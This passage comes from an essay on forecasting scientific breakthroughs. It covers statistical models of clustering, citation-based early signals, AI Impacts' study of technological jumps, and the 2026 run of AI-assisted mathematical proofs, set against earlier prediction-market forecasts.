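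They then applied it to Oklahoma, where other researchers had linked a sharp increase in earthquakes to the injection of fluids underground. After removing aftershocks, they had 1,199 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more between 1980 and 2015. The method found two changes in the rate, one in early 2009 and one around the end of 2013. When they left the aftershocks in, it also found a change in November 2011, but that was a burst of self-excitation after a magnitude 5.6 earthquake, not a change of regime. Seismologists have standard ways of removing aftershocks, but historians of science have no such method for breakthroughs, and their lists are much shorter.

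Forecasters can include a known trend in these models. *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (2025) does this by having a change multiply the rate that the trend predicts. If the trend predicts E events after the change and k occur, the estimated multiplier is (a + k)/(b + E), where a and b set the prior. Suppose a field's growth predicted two breakthroughs in the last decade and five occurred. With a = b = 2, the multiplier's prior average is 1 and its estimate is 7/4, so the forecaster should expect 1.75 times the trend rather than the 2.5 times observed.

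The rate of breakthroughs may also have changed more than once. *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation* (2025) estimates how the rate of dated archaeological samples varied over time, without fixing the number of changes in advance. Its prior makes very short periods between changes unlikely, which keeps the model from treating every small cluster as a change in the rate. A forecaster who uses such a model for breakthroughs should also allow for future changes.

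The evidence often won't show which model is right, but this matters less than one might expect when forecasting next year. For example, a forecaster could put half the weight on a constant rate and half on one of the three models with a raised rate.

| Model with the other half of the weight | Chance of at least one next year | Expected number 10 to 20 years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Regime change | 18% | 2.1 |
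| Self-excitation | 17% | 1.4 |
| Finite pool | 19% | 0.9 |

A research funder planning next year's budget mostly needs to know whether the rate of breakthroughs has risen, but someone deciding whether to build a laboratory that will operate for twenty years also needs to know why.

### Starting the clock at the run

When the period used to estimate the rate begins at the first breakthrough of a run, that breakthrough should not be counted, because it was certain to be included. Suppose a field had one breakthrough five years ago and another last year. Only the second is evidence about the rate, so the estimate should be 0.2 per year. Counting both is a common mistake, and it doubles the estimate to 0.4.

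When a window starts at the first event, Sevilla and Erdil's rule leaves that event out of the count. The invented field has five breakthroughs in a nine-year window, and their rule gives a 41% chance of another next year. Counting the first breakthrough would give 47%. The error from counting it shrinks as the number of events grows.

Even without it, the window excludes the 200 quieter years before the run, which is the larger problem. How much this matters depends on whether the recent past was unusual. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. They got 62% using only the last three such earthquakes and 56% using the last 14, which go back to 1906. For the invented field, the short window gives 41% and the full record gives 11% if the rate is constant. A forecaster who believes the rate has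 changed can give less weight to the older years, but should do so through the weights on the models, because dropping those years assumes that the change happened.

Another error comes from choosing a field to analyze only because it has had a run. Suppose 100 fields each have a constant rate of 0.1 per year, and one has five breakthroughs in a decade by chance. Someone who analyzes that field alone, using a = 1 and b = 10, will put the chance of another breakthrough next year at 25%, when the true chance is still 10%. Data from all 100 fields would have a variance-to-mean ratio close to 1, which implies a very large b, so the run would barely change the forecast.

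Bayes' rule still gives the right answer when a run prompted the forecast, if the forecaster uses the whole record and sets the initial weights as if the field had been picked at random. If about one field in twenty has had a recent regime change, the initial weight on a change should be 5%, not 50%. Even if the date of the change was named in advance, a likelihood ratio of 4.0 raises that weight to only 17%, and the probability of a breakthrough next year is 14%. Other evidence of a change, such as a much better instrument, justifies a higher initial weight, but the run itself doesn't, because it would then be counted twice.

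Field boundaries cause the same problem, because people tend to draw them around the run. Five breakthroughs in one branch of chemistry look less impressive if the other branches had none, and a forecaster who defines the field as that one branch leaves the others out. The safest approach is to fix the fields, the list and the starting date in advance, then forecast every field at regular intervals, including those with no recent breakthroughs.

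## How well have breakthroughs and waves been forecast?

Long-wave theorists tried to forecast runs of innovation and growth decades ahead. In the mid-1920s Kondratieff wrote that the long upswing in prices and output had probably ended between 1914 and 1920. The depression of the 1930s seemed to confirm this, but so would any severe slump in the next twenty years or so. Kondratieff was also forecasting the economy rather than the pace of innovation.

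Mensch made a much bolder forecast in 1975, expecting about two-thirds of the basic innovations of the second half of the twentieth century to come in the decade around 1989. That decade did bring the first commercial lithium-ion batteries and the public release of the World Wide Web, both in 1991, but the forecast is very hard to believe. Haustein and Neuwirth's list averages 1.44 basic innovations per year for 1927–1962. At that rate, about 17 appeared between 1950 and 1961. Even if the other 28 years had none, the decade around 1989 would need at least 34 to account for two-thirds of the half-century's total. That is 3.4 per year, nearly twice the rate in the busiest period Kleinknecht found on the same list.

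There may have been a smaller peak around 1989, but the lists used to find the waves can't confirm it. Silverberg and Verspagen's merged series stops in 1976, and extending it fairly would require applying the original compilers' rules to later decades.

The 61-year cycle that de Groot and Franses fitted to that series also implies a forecast. Its last peak in the data was in 1941, so the next should have come in 2002, thirteen years after the peak Mensch predicted. The next low point would be around 2032. If the cycle is real, the early 2030s should have fewer basic innovations than the long-run trend. Someone could test this by starting a list of basic innovations now.

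### Recognizing breakthroughs after publication

Spotting an important paper soon after it appears should be easier than forecasting a wave. In *Searching for new breakthroughs in science*, Winnink, Tijssen and van Raan tested five algorithms that look for unusual citation patterns in the first two to three years after publication. One looks for papers cited from many different fields. Another looks for papers where the number of new first authors citing them grows by at least 52 between the end of the first year and the end of the third.

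The Leiden researchers set these thresholds using known breakthroughs, such as the 2004 paper on graphene, and applied them to 2.7 million papers published in 1990–1994, most of which had played no part in setting the thresholds. The algorithms flagged 4,946 papers when fields were defined by journal and 15,074 when fields were defined by citation links.

Eight Nobel prizes had gone to work published in those five years, and the algorithms flagged at least one relevant paper for five of them. With only eight cases, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. Even the smaller set contained roughly a thousand flagged papers for each prize found. Many of these papers may be important without having won a prize. Thirteen of them are among the 100 most cited papers ever, but this is a weak check because the method itself uses citations.

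Winnink and colleagues call the flagged papers "breakouts" and leave experts to decide which are breakthroughs. They did not try to find chance discoveries, so the method probably misses some of the most surprising discoveries.

*Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (Hutchins, Davis and colleagues, 2019) predicted whether a clinical trial or guideline would eventually cite a paper. Its system used two years of citation data and was right 84% of the time. That figure overstates the system's skill, because most papers never get such a citation. If one in five does, always answering "no" would be right 80% of the time. The system's F1 score was 0.56 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that got such a citation with the share of papers with such a citation that were flagged, so a system that scored 56% on both would get 0.56.

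In all these cases the discovery has already been published. Recognizing it early can help a funder decide what to support, but it doesn't show when the next breakthrough will come.

### Signals before biomedical breakthroughs

*Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research* (Davis, Busse and colleagues, 2025) reports a signal in citation networks that can appear up to twelve years before a breakthrough. The signal appears five years ahead on average, according to *Making Our Own Luck*, an account of the work by Willis, a co-author.

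The team, then mostly at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), grouped about 18 million biomedical papers into about 50,000 topics, based on which papers are cited together. They chose 21 topics that had led to famous breakthroughs and looked at how each had developed. Townson (2026) reports in *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?* that they rebuilt the citation network for every year from 1981 to 2017 without using later papers, whose citations would have revealed which topics became important. The best indicator was a high share of new papers in a topic compared with the year before. Topics that led to breakthroughs also merged with others more often.

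The team then searched for the same signal in 1994–1997 and found 18 topics. Willis traces 17 of them to a breakthrough. The exception was COX-2 inhibitors, a group of painkillers that includes Vioxx. Researchers linked Vioxx to serious heart problems, and its manufacturer withdrew it. Townson counts two topics that have not received a major award, though one of them still might.

Seventeen out of 18 is a hit rate of 94%, with a plausible range of about 73% to nearly 100%. Picking 18 of 50,000 topics at random would probably find no breakthroughs, so the signal is clearly informative. But the 94% depends on the team's judgment of what counts as a breakthrough. The team included a set of questionnaires on the quality of life of people with HIV among the 17, although it could find no significant recognition for them. A stricter test would mix the flagged topics with other fast-growing ones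 and ask judges to identify the breakthroughs without knowing which topics had been flagged.

The timing of the signals is a bigger problem for the claim of prediction. Willis's main example is leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. Jeffrey Friedman's team identified the gene in 1994, and several groups showed in 1995 what the hormone does. The signal appeared in the data for 1996, after the discovery that later won a Lasker Award. Frances Arnold won a Nobel prize in 2018 for another of the 17, the directed evolution of enzymes, but she had first published that work in 1993. A third, the sequencing of the human genome, was the stated goal of a large public project that had begun in 1990. In these cases the algorithm detected a discovery early, or detected work towards a known target. Forecasting a discovery nobody has made yet is harder, and a hit rate that also counts these easier cases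 doesn't measure how often the method does that.

The signals also can't easily show whether breakthroughs cluster. Willis says that each year analyzed has four or five of them. If that is literally true of all eight years examined (1994–1997 and 2014–2017), the counts vary far less than would be expected by chance. A Poisson process with a mean of 4.5 would produce four or five in all eight years only about three times in 10,000. The most likely explanation is that the method picks out roughly the few most extreme topics each year, regardless of how many breakthroughs are coming.

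Willis proposes an experiment in which funders would take about 30 topics flagged between 2018 and 2023, give strong support to a random half, and compare the two halves after five and ten years. This would show whether extra money helps flagged topics, but not whether the flags are accurate, because there would be no unflagged topics for comparison. NIH now says its system detects topics likely to produce a breakthrough within two to twelve years, so its forecasts can be checked once twelve years have passed.

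Approved drugs are easier to count than breakthroughs. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* (2026) reports that a similar approach flagged 80% of the drugs in its test before approval, and 65% at least eight years before. Such forecasts are useful to investors and funders, but drugs take many years to get from the laboratory to approval, so much of the underlying science would already have been published by the time the forecasts were made. The hit rate also has to be weighed against the share of flagged topics that never lead to a drug, since flagging every topic would catch every drug.

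### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) shows how often simple trend forecasts fail badly. It looked for sudden jumps in measures of technology such as bridge length, explosive power and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measures each jump by how many years early the new level arrived, given the earlier rate of progress. Suppose a measure was at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new invention takes it to 800 today, that is 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

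Of the 38 trends the researchers examined, 20 (53%) had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 (39%) had one of more than a hundred. Many of these trends were too irregular to say what should have come next, so the researchers also judged which jumps clearly departed from the earlier trend and called these robust. Twelve trends (32%) had a robust jump of more than a hundred years.

These shares are too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that had jumped. They started from about ninety suggested cases, according to AI Impacts (2019). Even in the chosen trends, an average of only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years' progress, though the image data covered only a few years.

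The size of a jump also depends heavily on the assumed trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and against that trend it was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

One of the study's questions was whether a trend that has jumped before is more likely to jump again. The table compares the published counts with the counts expected if the same number of jumps were scattered at random over the 38 trends.

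| Type of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one | Expected by chance | Trends with two or more | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All over 10 years | 88 | 20 | 34.2 | 14 | 25.6 |
| Over 100 years | 39 | 15 | 24.4 | 10 | 10.4 |
| Robust, over 10 years | 20 | 16 | 15.5 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Robust, over 100 years | 14 | 12 | 11.7 | 2 | 2.0 |

When all jumps are counted, some trends have far more than their share. One jump may lead to another, or some trends may just be more irregular or have longer records. The robust jumps are spread across trends almost exactly as expected by chance, so there is no sign that a clear jump makes another more likely. But there are too few robust jumps for this comparison to detect a moderate effect. The trends also aren't fully independent, since a single event sometimes caused a jump in several of them.

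Forecasters could have predicted some of the jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of missiles that could cross the Atlantic. A missile unpowered for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to get that far. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so anyone following both trends could have expected the record speed for delivering a weapon across the ocean to jump once rockets had the range. The first successful test was in 1957.

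Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, were harder to predict. Physicists thought theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found an unexpected material that worked at around that temperature, a jump equal to 26 years of progress at the earlier rate. The next year a related material reached more than 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years. The pace of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin per year. The first discovery was a good reason to expect another because it revealed a new family of materials to try.

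### The date of the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a rare case in which years of public forecasts can be compared with the date of a proof. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and computer checks soon confirmed it (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, wrote that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

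The forecast comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, identifies the question as "When will the Riemann Hypothesis be resolved?", so a disproof would count too. In 2021, the median prediction was 2067, according to Metaculus' essay *Riemann Hypothesis*, which also includes two estimates based on Laplace's rule.

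The essay's first estimate assumed that effort on the problem had grown by 2% a year since 1859, which makes the total effort equal to about 50 years of work at the 2021 level. Treating 50 years as the average wait gives a median wait of 50 × ln 2, or about 35 years, and a date of 2056. The second estimate used the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. One had been solved by 2021, which gave a date of 2073.

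The first estimate left out growth in effort after 2021. Including continued 2% growth would have moved its date to about 2047. If AI multiplied the effort by ten, the 35 years of work would take three and a half years. The assumption that mathematicians would keep working at much the same pace was a bigger problem than the formula.

Forecasts changed a lot before the proof. In the table, the later spread of Metaculus forecasts comes from a listing beside casens (2021), *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?*, and a separate Metaculus forecast comes from a listing beside isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*. The figures for Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, come from *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, where no more than about twenty people had bet, and from a larger market listed by CoinRithm.

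| Date of forecast | Site | What it forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Metaculus | Date of resolution | Median 2067 |
| After July 2025 | Metaculus | Date of resolution | Median April 2044 |
| October 2025 | Manifold | Proof by 2028 | 14% |
| Late 2025 | Metaculus, separate question | Date of solution | December 2059 |
| February 2026 | Manifold | Proof by 2028 | 25% |
| June 2026 | Manifold | AI resolves it before 2035 | 42% |
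| July 2026 | Metaculus | Date of resolution | 2040s |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | Date of resolution | 2035 |

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven prize problems, followed by 722 manuscripts on open problems on October 6, including one on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The Metaculus median moved from the 2040s to 2035. If the hazard rate is constant within each forecast, forecasters roughly doubled it, from 3–5% to about 8% per year, which was still far too small a reaction to the run of results.

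Some of the delay probably arose because many users don't keep their forecasts up to date. As Mowshowitz points out, this means the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035. In June, when the Metaculus median was still in the 2040s, the Manifold market already gave a 42% chance of a resolution by AI before 2035. Experts who gave a fresh answer did no better. According to Häggström, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the announcement.

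### What one surprise can show

A median date should be too late half the time. The forecast with a median of April 2044 had a range of June 2030 to February 2075, which on Metaculus normally covers the middle half of the distribution. Forecasters therefore gave about a 25% chance to a date before June 2030. Spread evenly over the years, that implies roughly a 5–10% chance of a resolution by the end of 2026, so the proof was surprising under that forecast but not absurdly unlikely.

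The phrase "one week earlier" also makes the error sound worse than it was. At a hazard rate of 8% per year, the chance of a proof in any given week is about 0.15%. Even at 50% per year, the median predicted date would have been more than a year away. According to Alpöge's timeline, the proof of a generalized version was finished on November 16, so the people closest to the work knew far more than the public did a week before the announcement.

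The early proof is still evidence about which forecaster had the better estimate. A proof in the next week was about six times as likely if the yearly chance was 50% as if it was 8%. Someone who had given the higher estimate a 10% chance of being right, and the lower one 90%, would raise the higher estimate's chance to 40%. One early proof is therefore a good reason to take faster forecasts much more seriously, but not to discard the slower ones.

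It is much weaker evidence about whether forecasters are too slow in general. People discuss this forecast partly because it failed, although Yudkowsky reasonably replies that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Someone looking for a good or bad forecast could have found either on Metaculus. By January 2025, its question *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* stood at 58%, and the Navier–Stokes solution came in 2026. But in late 2025, a similar question there had a median of September 2031, with less than a 25% chance before October 2028.

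A fair test would score forecasts on many questions chosen in advance, including those still open. Even then, a dozen mathematical problems solved early in 2026 would not count as a dozen independent forecasting failures, because forecasters who underestimated AI would have been wrong about all of them for the same reason.

Forecasters can also overreact to a surprise. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the chance that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% on real-money prediction markets, according to a post quoted by Mowshowitz. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, but in the example above, the proof was at most six times as likely under one view as under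 the other, which would justify raising 5% to no more than 24%. Traders may have had other reasons for the rest of the increase, such as rumors of another proof.

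## What kind of cluster is the run of AI proofs in mathematics of 2026?

Before 2026, famous conjectures took a long time to resolve. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal's study for AI Impacts, took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and solved, and updated the list in 2020. Because many were still open, it used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts the conjectures solved at each age as a share of those still open at that age. The fraction still open halved about every 117 years, which corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 0.6% per year (ln 2 divided by 117).

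Bergal warns of several biases in the rate. It would be too high if people remember old conjectures better when someone has solved them, and too low for conjectures in general if especially hard ones become better known.

The Millennium Prize Problems give a similar figure. From 2000 to the end of 2025, mathematicians solved one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, in about 156 problem-years, a rate of 0.6% per problem per year. In 2026 AI systems solved two of the remaining six, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. At the earlier rate, the chance of two or more solutions in a given year is about 5 in 10,000, and the chance of at least one such year between 2000 and 2026 is about 1.4%. The list dates from 2000, so nobody chose the problems to fit the run, and luck is a poor explanation.

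### The record by date

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the tipping point to July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The table lists nine of the best-known announcements of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Result | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | Erdős problem 728, on divisibility | GPT-5.2 Pro, prompted by Kevin Barreto and Liam Price |
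| May 20 | Counterexample to the unit distance conjecture | Internal OpenAI model |
| July 19 | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | Claude Fable 5, used by Levent Alpöge |
| August 1 | Ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra |
| September 8 | Navier–Stokes problem | Internal OpenAI model, stronger than GPT-6 Astra |
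| October 6 | 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results | Same internal model |
| October 26 | Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI system |
| November 20 | Riemann hypothesis | Internal Claude models, guided by Alpöge |
| December 2 | One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Internal version of Google's Gemini 4, guided by Carlo Pagano |

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems that vary widely in difficulty. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the first two results in the table. The unit distance problem, which is to find how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, is far more important than problem 728. The Jacobian conjecture concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, dates the counterexample to July 19.

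The next three entries come from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) covers the Yang–Mills proof, which shows that the theory of the particles carrying the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined. Proving this is half of another Millennium problem. The date for the Riemann hypothesis comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports the Cohen–Lenstra result, which concerns the statistics of number-theoretic objects called class groups.

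### How many problems the models tried

A list of successes can't show how often AI succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". A few teams have published both their successes and their failures.

| Test, with date of results | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Erdős problems listed as open (January) | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
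| Google DeepMind, open Erdős problems written in formal logic (May) | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI, hard Erdős problems, using Astra (September) | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI, problems from many fields (October) | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| First Proof, research problems with known short proofs, best system (October) | 10 | 9 | 90% |

The DeepMind figures come from Quanta Magazine. In January the company's researchers also found forgotten solutions to nine other problems on the list. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a stricter test on 68 open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked for their importance and difficulty. Each model had $300 per problem and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. First Proof (2026) used problems that its organizers knew had solutions of at most 12 pages, which helps explain the very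 high score.

The rise from 0.6% to 9% exaggerates how fast the models improved, because the problems and budgets changed too. OpenAI's count of 372 results also exaggerates their progress. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the results, or about 234, are full solutions, and another 27% solve special cases. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

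Even so, 234 full solutions are far more than the old pace would produce. OpenAI began training the model on August 28, 39 days before the release. At 0.6% per year, about 4,000 problems would yield two or three solutions in that time. But that rate is probably too low for less famous problems. On Bloom's website, which lists every known Erdős problem, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" in the 20 months to August 2025, or about 67 a year. If about 600 were open at a time, the rate was 11% per year. Some of these changes only recorded rediscovered old proofs, so 11% overstates the rate of new solutions, but even at that rate 4,000 problems would yield only about 47 solutions in 39 days.

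The number of Erdős problems solved also kept growing before the big announcements. Dahlgren's *AI for mathematics* (2026) put the number solved with AI help at around 50 by late March. On September 1, Epoch AI counted 1,217 problems on Bloom's site, of which 652 were still open.

### Hundreds of results on one day

Leech and colleagues suggest that October 6 may have been the biggest single day in the history of mathematics. It was the biggest day for publication, but the model could have found the results at any time in the previous 39 days, an average of nine or ten a day.

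A batch like this can create an enormous false cluster. If we count every group of results separately, the table of announcements has 388 events from January to November, and their monthly counts have a variance-to-mean ratio of 356, almost entirely because of one upload. If we count each announcement once, there are eight events and the ratio is 0.6, well within the range expected from a Poisson process with a constant rate. This lower ratio isn't evidence against clustering, because it is based on only eight announcements, which were picked for their fame.

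The number of breakthroughs in the batch also depends on the measure. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and about 156 of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues count 90 results on an AI-generated list of the 500 most important open problems, and at least three worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics.

Using the dates of discovery would remove the one-day spike but not the larger cluster, since hundreds of problems would still have been solved within six weeks. These solutions give a forecaster hundreds of observations of what one model can solve, but something closer to a single observation of how quickly better models arrive.

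### Better models as a shared cause

Many unrelated fields sped up together in 2026, which points to a shared cause. OpenAI's list of ten results from August includes work in high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory, operator algebras, quantum complexity and lattice cryptography. Such a range is hard to explain by one proof leading to the next. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so most of the results did not need a large coordinated effort.

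The timing of the proofs also follows improvements in the models. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI's Noam Brown said in August that the company had tried other major problems, apparently including Millennium problems, without success. A month later a stronger model solved Navier–Stokes within 88 hours. This is close to a before-and-after test of the model, but the effort may have changed too. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on Navier–Stokes, and one of its researchers put the computing cost at several million dollars.

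In Epoch AI's test, which kept the budget fixed, Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models solved none. Including repeat attempts, Astra solved one of the two problems in six out of six attempts and the other in four out of four, always for less than $300. The agent setup varied between Astra's attempts, but its repeated success makes a real difference between the models much more likely than luck.

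Another part of the shared cause is an increase in attempts. AI companies realized in early 2026 that Bloom's site could serve as a benchmark, and they began testing models on hundreds of its problems at a time. The unit distance counterexample came out of one such test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Models were now making serious attempts at many problems that nobody had worked on seriously for years, which would have raised the number of solutions even if the models had stopped improving.

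In fluids, earlier human work was another shared cause. On September 7, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Alpöge had used AI to solve several problems closely related to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had proved a weaker result of the same kind by 2023.

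The 12-hour gap is weaker evidence that the problem had become ripe than it looks, because the two teams influenced each other's timing. A rumor about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work prompted OpenAI to start, and Buckmaster and Alpöge published early after word of their progress reached OpenAI. The shared method is better evidence of ripeness than the dates.

### Proofs that led to other proofs

Some results did lead to others. Bloom and three other mathematicians used techniques related to those in the unit distance counterexample to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture is, roughly, that a set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. By August 1, OpenAI had listed this paper and four others as research that followed from the counterexample.

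Navier–Stokes is an even clearer case, because OpenAI describes the steps. Nearly 100 agents first worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and showed that such a fluid's motion can break down. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. It also passed useful ideas between groups of agents, including the group that found the proof.

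Some papers within the October batch are also linked. Leech and colleagues found four papers that cite the one on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Another paper, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two new results from the same release. All of these papers appeared together, so a test based on publication dates would have missed the links.

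The branching ratio can only be estimated roughly. Adding the Euler and sum-product results to the nine announcements makes eleven, and at least two of these used an earlier result on the list. That suggests a ratio of at least 0.18, compared with about 0.4 for the quantum physics of 1925–1928. The true ratio could be higher, since some links may be undocumented, or lower, since counting uses tends to overstate how often one result led to another.

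The weaker Riemann result came in October and the full proof in November, but that order alone doesn't show that the first result helped cause the second. If models are improving, they will usually solve the easier version of a problem first, even if nobody uses that solution to solve the harder one.

News of a success can also prompt work without conveying any mathematics. A false rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved led OpenAI to try every open Millennium problem within days. In fact, Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a version of the Euler problem and had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

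Triggering probably explains some of the most famous results better than it explains the total number of results. Five papers followed the unit distance counterexample in about ten weeks, while one new model produced 372 groups of results in less than six weeks.

### Are the easy problems going first?

The run began with a minor Erdős problem in January and reached the Riemann hypothesis in November. We would expect this order if the easy problems were running out, but also if the models kept improving while most easy problems remained unsolved. A better test is to keep the model fixed and see whether it runs out of problems it can solve.

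Epoch AI came close to doing this. Its first run of Astra cost about $20,000 and solved two of the 68 problems. Further attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, solved three more and raised the total cost to more than $220,000. The average cost per newly solved problem rose from about $10,000 to at least $67,000. Another 172 attempts went to problems that Astra never solved. Astra seems to have solved most of the problems on the list that it could solve at this price. But some attempts may have failed because Astra had to write its proofs in Lean. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

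When one model runs out of problems it can solve, mathematics may still have others that the next model can solve. On Epoch AI's list, for example, the weaker models' failures left problems for Astra to solve.

The October results also suggest that AI can solve problems people care about. The 90 results on the list of 500 important problems imply a success rate of at least 18%, even if OpenAI tried all 500, compared with 9% across all 4,000 problems. But an AI system ranked the problems by importance, not difficulty, and a famous problem may have more useful earlier work for a model to build on.

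Progress has been more limited on the ranks of elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, after it had risen only from 28 to 29 in the previous two decades. AI sped up the search, but the new curves came from a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and the main theoretical question, whether ranks have an upper limit, is still open. This fits a shared cause that helps some kinds of work much more than others.

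### What to watch in 2027

The most useful test of depletion would be to give a stronger model the 3,600 or so problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve, with the same amount of computing per problem. If it again solved about 9%, or another 330 problems, better models would be outpacing depletion. A much lower share would suggest that the remaining problems are much harder. OpenAI would have to publish the full list of problems before the attempt so that others could check the result.

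Epoch AI's models work without internet access but can read an offline collection of mathematics papers. To test for self-excitation, someone could run Astra again on the unsolved problems, once with the original collection and once with the proofs published since August added. If Astra solves more problems with the new papers, earlier proofs are helping to produce later ones. If only newer models do better, improvements in the models matter more. With so few problems, an increase from two solutions to five could easily be luck, so the test would need either a much longer list or many attempts per problem.

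A pause between releases of stronger models would also help distinguish the possible causes. If triggering is strong, solutions should keep coming during the pause as mathematicians and existing models build on earlier proofs. If the main cause is a jump in model ability, each new model should bring a burst of solutions that fades within weeks or months. Depletion would make each burst smaller than the last on problems of similar difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems could help with that comparison because mathematicians have rated how notable a solution to each would be, though notable problems are not always the hardest.

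First Proof plans its next batch for the first half of January. The best system has already scored 9 out of 10, so the cost per problem and the scores of weaker systems may be more informative than the top score. Astra alone solved seven problems in October, two more than OpenAI's model solved in the previous batch.

A fall in the number of solutions in 2027 would not by itself show depletion, because people may try fewer problems. An advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study has asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. OpenAI has defended its decision to continue, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), but it or another company could still stop. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had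 stopped trying because AI had left "no point anymore". The advisory group has also asked companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. If they also published the date of each proof and the number of failed attempts, researchers could distinguish a real slowdown from a change in what people try or when they publish.

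## Do advances in AI itself come in runs, and what follows for AI forecasts?

The proofs of 2026 were breakthroughs made with AI, and many followed improvements in the models. Breakthroughs in how AI is built should be counted separately, and there are far fewer of them. One model produced 372 groups of results in mathematics but may itself depend on only a few major ideas about design and training. The pace of such ideas affects how soon the next burst of proofs comes, so a forecaster needs to know whether these ideas also come in runs.

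### A few large innovations

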